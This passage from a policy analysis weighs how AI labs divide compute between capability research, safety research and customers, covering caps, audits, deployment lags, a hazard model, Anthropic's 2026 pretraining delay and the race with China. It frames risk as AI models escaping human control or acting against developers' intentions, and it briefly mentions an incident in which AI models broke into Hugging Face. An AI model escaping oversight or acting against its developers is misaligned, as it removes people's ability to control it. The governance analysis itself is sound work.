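A strict rule also has a drawback. Alignment training that made models more useful would count toward a cap on capability research, so a lab that wanted to do more of it would have to give up other capability work. Westover and Sheffield suggest that dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or product development would make their definition easier to apply. Without the safety exemption, a cap would restrict even research whose only purpose is safety.

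They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which is less certain. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It suggests that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. A lab's capability share could therefore fall a lot while its research slowed much less. But Barnett also found that the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations was doubling every year, so small experiments may become less important over time.

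### What filings, laws and evaluators already reveal

Anthropic's share filing contains audited annual accounts, which show how much the company spends on compute. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the filing doesn't report how many tokens the company's models process for customers, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. With both figures, outsiders could estimate how much compute serves customers and how much is left for everything else. Strauss and O'Reilly want common definitions for such figures, like those that US regulators require oil and gas producers to use when reporting output, prices and costs.

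Spending will also become a poorer guide to compute use. Anthropic used to record most of its cloud costs as capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, and accounting rules spread the cost of that equipment over time.

In some places, regulators can see more than investors. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that labs still partly decide what terms such as "frontier" and "safe" mean. It proposes a public list of the choices behind safety claims, such as when a lab stops testing. Such a list could also include how a lab separates safety research from capability research.

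Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the groundwork US states have laid for audits of safety protocols and legal compliance. A lab could pass such an audit without revealing how it divides its compute. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California lawmakers also passed SB 813 in 2026, which is meant to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028.

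Evaluators who work with a lab can learn things it doesn't publish. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages missing from the report's public version and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Anthropic wants its embedded evaluators to monitor measures such as the split of its compute. This plan comes closest to Larsen and Dean's proposal, but Anthropic chose the categories itself, and its arrangement with the evaluators is voluntary.

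Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks labs to disclose how much compute they used to train each model. Labs already know these figures and could publish them immediately. This would help people understand AI progress but would show little about how labs divide their compute, since final training runs take only a small share of research compute.

### Trade secrets, privacy and avoidance

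A lab might object that frequent disclosures would help its competitors. A sudden rise in capability research could reveal that a large training run had begun. Competitors could also combine the split with spending figures to estimate roughly how much the lab was investing in research. By You's calculation, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter, so a capability share of 64% would mean about $25 billion a year.

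Publishing the figures a few months late would reduce the first problem. A lab could also show the details only to its auditor. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential. Without it, though, outsiders would have to trust the auditor's conclusion. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes similar rules for risk reports, under which evaluators should see unredacted reports but keep a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. The 30 sampled projects should be less sensitive than most research, since the lab itself says they don't make its models more capable.

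Protecting customers' privacy makes a thorough audit harder. Some customers use AI models on the condition that the lab keeps no record of their conversations. For these customers, Larsen and Dean's log would include the number of tokens but no transcripts, so an auditor could see how much compute an account used but not what the model did with it. Lifland warns that a model serving outside customers could do AI research that ends up back at the lab. Checking who owns the largest accounts would help, without requiring anyone to read ordinary customers' conversations.

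Labs could also reshape their work to fit the rules, for example by splitting a large computing job into smaller ones that stay below a legal threshold. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect this. Such detection helps less when the dispute is about a job's purpose, because safety and capability experiments can use hardware in the same way. An auditor would then need the code, the data and some knowledge of what the lab did with the results.

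All of this depends on auditors who are financially independent enough to disagree with the lab. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI paid for them. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from strict accreditation rules, but her question is fair. Anthropic suggests in its framework that evaluators be paid from a common industry fund and that highly rated ones be assigned to labs at random, so that a lab can't choose the most lenient.

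## Should more compute go to safety, and who should give it up?

The case for giving safety research more compute is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much an extra chip-hour reduces risk, so every proposed percentage of a lab's compute is a judgement. Unless a lab has idle chips, the extra compute must come from capability research or from serving customers. Taking it from capability research also delays more capable models.

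### Proposals for changing the split

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. Their proposal was about money rather than compute, and ethical use covers more than safety research. Still, a third of Anthropic's research compute would be more than five times the 6% that went to safety research in one week of July 2026. If research takes 60% of the company's compute, giving safety a third of that would raise its share of the total from 3.6% to 20%.

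The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that labs use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. The group would impose limits this strict once AI can do all of a lab's coding, but it recommends trying a safety minimum of 5 to 20% now.

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a cap on capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds ever more capable AI. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

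Most of the compute that a cap frees might not go to safety research. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative example, a lab that slows down uses 51% of its compute to serve customers instead of 19%, and 11% for research outside capabilities instead of 4%. Safety research would then benefit mainly from having more time.

The time a lab would lose by capping capability research depends on how strongly that research relies on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a lab cut capability research from 64% to 15% of its compute, that research would have 23% of its previous chips. By this formula, its pace would fall to 52% of what it was if the lab kept the same labour, or to 23% if AI agents running on the remaining chips did all the work. But if the lab's fleet quadrupled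 every year, capability research would regain its original number of chips after about a year, even under the cap.

Other proposals restrict which models a lab may use for capability research. Under a deployment lag, a lab must wait a fixed time after training a model before using it to help build a successor. The AI Futures Project suggested nine months, while Amodei wants a law that starts with 60 to 90 days. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would begin with 10 days and let the lab continue training during the wait. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the lab to make the model public for at least 90 days first.

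During the wait, the lab can keep using its previous model, which may be only slightly worse, so research slows but doesn't stop. The table compares projected delays for these waits and for the cap. The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the other waiting-period figures come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

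| Measure | Milestone | Projected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI research fully automated | 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months |
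| 15% cap on capability research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

All these projections come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two members of the group, elifland and romeo (2026), rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later.

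SB 27, a California bill introduced on December 8, 2026, would do that from April 2027, but it doesn't yet say how high the cap or how long the lag would be. It would also let a state office set a minimum amount of safety compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). Their main worry is that labs could do much of their research with smaller models, because the bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of a recent frontier run.

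### Why leave the decision to labs?

Labs know, as a regulator does not, which safety experiments are ready to run and whether their researchers lack chips, people or ideas. A fixed minimum for safety compute could push a lab to use it on weak projects or to relabel existing work as safety research. Labs also have some reasons of their own to be careful. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

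Amodei thinks competition can improve safety too, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that almost every time, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a lab has to stay near the front for this to work well, which encourages everyone to build superintelligence faster. He also thinks Anthropic's own safety standard is badly inadequate.

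These are good arguments against a rigid percentage, but they don't solve the incentive problem. A lab gets most of the profit from a more capable model, while everyone would suffer if it escaped human control. Even a well-run lab will therefore tend to give safety less compute than the public would want. OpenAI's 20% pledge also shows that a voluntary promise may mean little when nobody has defined or checked it.

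### How Gan's model works

Gan asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. In the model, one lab starts with AI that can do all its coding and finishes with AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. The lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

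Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 at this pace:

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

Here *K* is the lab's total compute and *x* is the share used for capability research. The term φ(*F*) is how much the lab's current AI helps with research, and it grows tenfold over the period. The elasticity, ε, is 1/2. A lab that halved *x* would finish 4.1 months late. The delay would be 7.5 months with a fixed number of chips, but growing compute makes up part of the loss.

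The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The chance of this happening in a given month, if it hasn't happened already, is the hazard:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

State risk, *h*(*F*), builds up each month a lab stays at a given level of capability, because its models have repeated chances to act against their developers' intentions. Step risk, *k*(*F*), comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. A lab that takes longer to make the same progress faces more state risk and the same step risk.

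Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both risks. At a safety share of 5% it grows by 0.086 a month, so about eight months of research halves all later hazard. Gan assumes half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns by studying models in use. The other half scales with the square root of the safety share, so doubling safety compute speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

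A regulator then chooses the split that minimises the chance of catastrophe, provided that no capability arrives more than 12 months late and customers lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. If customers provide all the extra compute at a constant rate, the safety share can rise to 14.8%, and customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. This reduces their compute by 22% but the value they receive by only about half that percentage, because Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of compute.

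### Who should pay, according to the model?

Starting from that split, one more unit of safety compute reduces hazard 25% more if it comes from capability research, because safety researchers also get more time. But customers then wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for extra compute, since Gan assumes the lab stops capability research at the end of the period and can then offer them the chips it used for that research. How much the delay hurts customers depends on how much of that compute they could use.

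| Source of the next unit of safety compute | Hazard removed per unit of lost customer value |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers could later use all its compute | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers could later use none of it | 0.111 |

Taking compute for safety research from customers is as good as taking it from capability research if customers would end up with 63.5% of the lab's compute. If they would end up with more, the extra compute for safety should come from them, and if they would end up with less, some should come from capability research too.

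That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Safety research keeps 5% of compute at the end of the period, so customers can never have more than 95%. If the threshold is above 95%, capability research is always the better source of extra compute for safety.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main case | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
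| Elasticity of 0.3 | 98.2% |
| Elasticity of 1 | 41.1% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Customers may lose up to 34.5% of their value | 106.5% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |

A higher threshold makes capability research a better source of safety compute. Taking a point of compute from a large research budget causes less delay than taking it from a small one. Customers become a worse source as their share shrinks, because each remaining chip is worth more to them. The length of the 18-month period has little effect on the threshold, which is 60.9% if the period is doubled to 36 months.

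Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. In Gan's model, capability research is always the better source when it uses more than 64% of compute, and at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. But that figure covers more than research. If Anthropic's research share is closer to 60%, it is still better in the model to take compute from customers, provided they could use the chips that capability research would eventually free up. The elasticity is also close to the threshold where the answer changes. Below 0.31, capability research is always the better source, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI was about one third.

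### Why spend early?

Safety knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows, and in the model three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them early, because AI models are less capable then and each chip is less useful to them. The best schedule Gan found gives safety more than a third of the compute at the start and reduces that share to 5% by the halfway point.

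The table shows the results when customers fund all the extra safety compute. None of these schedules delays capabilities.

| Safety share | Probability of catastrophe (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for the first three tenths of capability development, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages, starting above a third | 51% |

The AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. It thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when risk is highest and more capable AI can help with the research. Gan's main case leaves out this help because it assumes a month of safety work adds the same knowledge at any level of capability. Safety research would have to become more than 3.16 times as productive over the period before it could reverse the advantage of starting early. That is plausible if, as Amodei argues, the models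 of 2023 were very poor subjects for alignment research. Spending early is therefore less clearly right than the table suggests.

### Does more compute reliably buy safety?

The fall from 75% to 51% depends on assumed risks, so it is not an estimate of the danger from AI. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also supposed that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause has this effect. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the best schedule reduces it to 14%.

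Both results come from cutting the total hazard roughly in half, which depends on the very optimistic assumption that a year of ordinary safety research removes almost two thirds of all later danger. No experiment supports an effect that large. Published successes address particular failures, mostly in small models, and don't always carry over to larger ones.

The model gives a weaker case for more compute than for more time. Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only 36%. The model leaves out researchers, so even that figure might be too high for a lab that lacks people to plan experiments and check results. In a more pessimistic case, safety research is less productive, its results carry over poorly to stronger models, and some of it also advances capabilities. The same increase in the safety share then reduces the risk only from 98.6% to 98.1%.

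If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down makes the outcome worse in this model, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous level of capability. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the lab reaches the final level. In a case where the danger continues, the chosen rule still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. Safety research can still be worthwhile despite these cases, but its benefit depends heavily on the quality of the work and on what happens after the lab reaches the final level.

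### What if only one lab slows down?

Gan's model has only one lab and represents competitors through the 12-month limit on delays. The AI Futures Project gives a similar figure for how long China would need to catch up if American labs stopped. But Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that delayed for the full 12 months could fall far behind.

A single lab also can't remove the danger from its competitors' models. Suppose three labs each contribute a third of the hazard in Gan's example. If only one adopts the best schedule, the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 69%, compared with 51% if all three adopt it. The other labs might then speed up or copy the methods the first lab discovers.

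Rules that applied to all American labs would reduce this problem. Larsen and Dean also hope that audited disclosures would make voluntary slowdowns easier, because a lab could check that its competitors had slowed down too.

### Anthropic's decisions in November 2026

Anthropic is the clearest example of one lab acting first. In late November it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. According to Rojas, Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

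Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay, "but far from all" of it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for capability research.

Anthropic has said where it is moving staff, but how it is using the chips intended for pretraining during the pause isn't publicly known. In the comments on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asked whether Anthropic was using the time and compute for post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a finished product. That would fit a normal development cycle, since Anthropic had released two new models on November 9. Another reader thought an employee would expose such a deception, but neither reader had any evidence about how the chips were being used.

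Delaying the run could free fairly little compute. An illustrative fleet of 2.4 million H100-equivalents provides 2.4 billion chip-hours in six weeks. A frontier run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 56 million chip-hours, or 2% of that, and a run ten times as large would need 23%. The delayed run will also still need those chips in January, so safety research would get them for a few weeks at most unless Anthropic permanently changes how it splits its compute.

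Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a close race. These views are compatible because the next model could arrive weeks late and cost Anthropic sales, while continued experiments let later models catch up almost completely.

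By the same modelling, the 14-day wait matters more if Anthropic keeps it for every new model, but a few weeks' delay is still far less than the year or two Amodei hopes pacing can gain. The transfer of more than 100 technical employees may matter more for safety than either measure, but the AI Futures Project's estimates of delay don't measure its value.

### Would China take the lead?

Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-year delay could therefore erase that lead if China kept its current pace.

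China might not be able to catch up if American labs slowed down. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because Chinese companies rely on copying American methods and training on the outputs of American models. Slowing down would also give American labs time to improve their security. If China could steal a model's weights, they could lose their lead overnight, however fast they worked.

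Parrack argues instead that the main American advantage is compute. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese competitor, which he thinks could make its research 1.9 times as fast. Some gaps are much wider. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

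Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and China uses half a unit for research. The United States could match that research compute and still have 8.5 units for everything else, 17 times as much as China. On these figures, American labs could slow down a lot without losing their lead in research.

The argument is weaker if China pools its compute and American labs can't, an objection Parrack also considers. If the two countries have nearly all the world's AI compute, China has about 10%, and a single project using half of that would have 5%. OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so a 15% cap would leave it only about 2% for capability research. The five largest American labs together would have 6 to 7%. The United States could therefore stay ahead under a strict cap only if its labs shared their research or the government relaxed the cap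 when China got close. The AI Futures Project proposes speeding up again if China gets close.

People disagree about how much delay is enough. Amodei seems to think that a moderate slowdown in the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. If he is right, a domestic cap is useful mainly because it gives governments time to negotiate that agreement.

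### What would customers lose?

Customers would lose the most if labs took compute for safety from the share that serves them, as in Gan's main case. They might get slower answers, stricter usage limits or higher prices. Gan's 11.5% limit is based on an index of the service's value, so it doesn't show how much revenue a lab would lose or which customers would suffer.

A cap on capability research would instead give customers more compute at first, about 2.7 times as much as before in Larsen and Dean's example. Anthropic tells investors that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so it could probably sell a good part of the extra. Those sales would also help a lab meet its minimum payments to cloud companies during a slowdown. Customers would lose out later because better models would be delayed, and the loss could be large if, for example, those models sped up medical research.

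### What about safety work that also advances capabilities?

Giving safety research more compute could bring dangerous models sooner if the research also makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean's strict definition of capability research would limit this risk, but it could also discourage some useful safety work.

The AI Futures Project suggests requiring labs to publish the code and results of any work that counts toward the safety minimum. A lab would then have little reason to use that compute for capability research, because it would pay for work that also benefits its competitors. But it might also keep its best models and methods out of the experiments, which would make the results less relevant to frontier AI. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the minimum only if the research seemed to help safety more than capabilities.

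Gan also tested the case of a regulator who must choose a fixed split before knowing how safety research works. If safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the chosen split is at most 0.15 percentage points riskier than the best fixed split that a regulator who knew could choose. If it does, the difference can reach 5.9 points. A regulator with limited time might therefore learn more from checking how much safety work advances capabilities than from looking for the ideal percentage.
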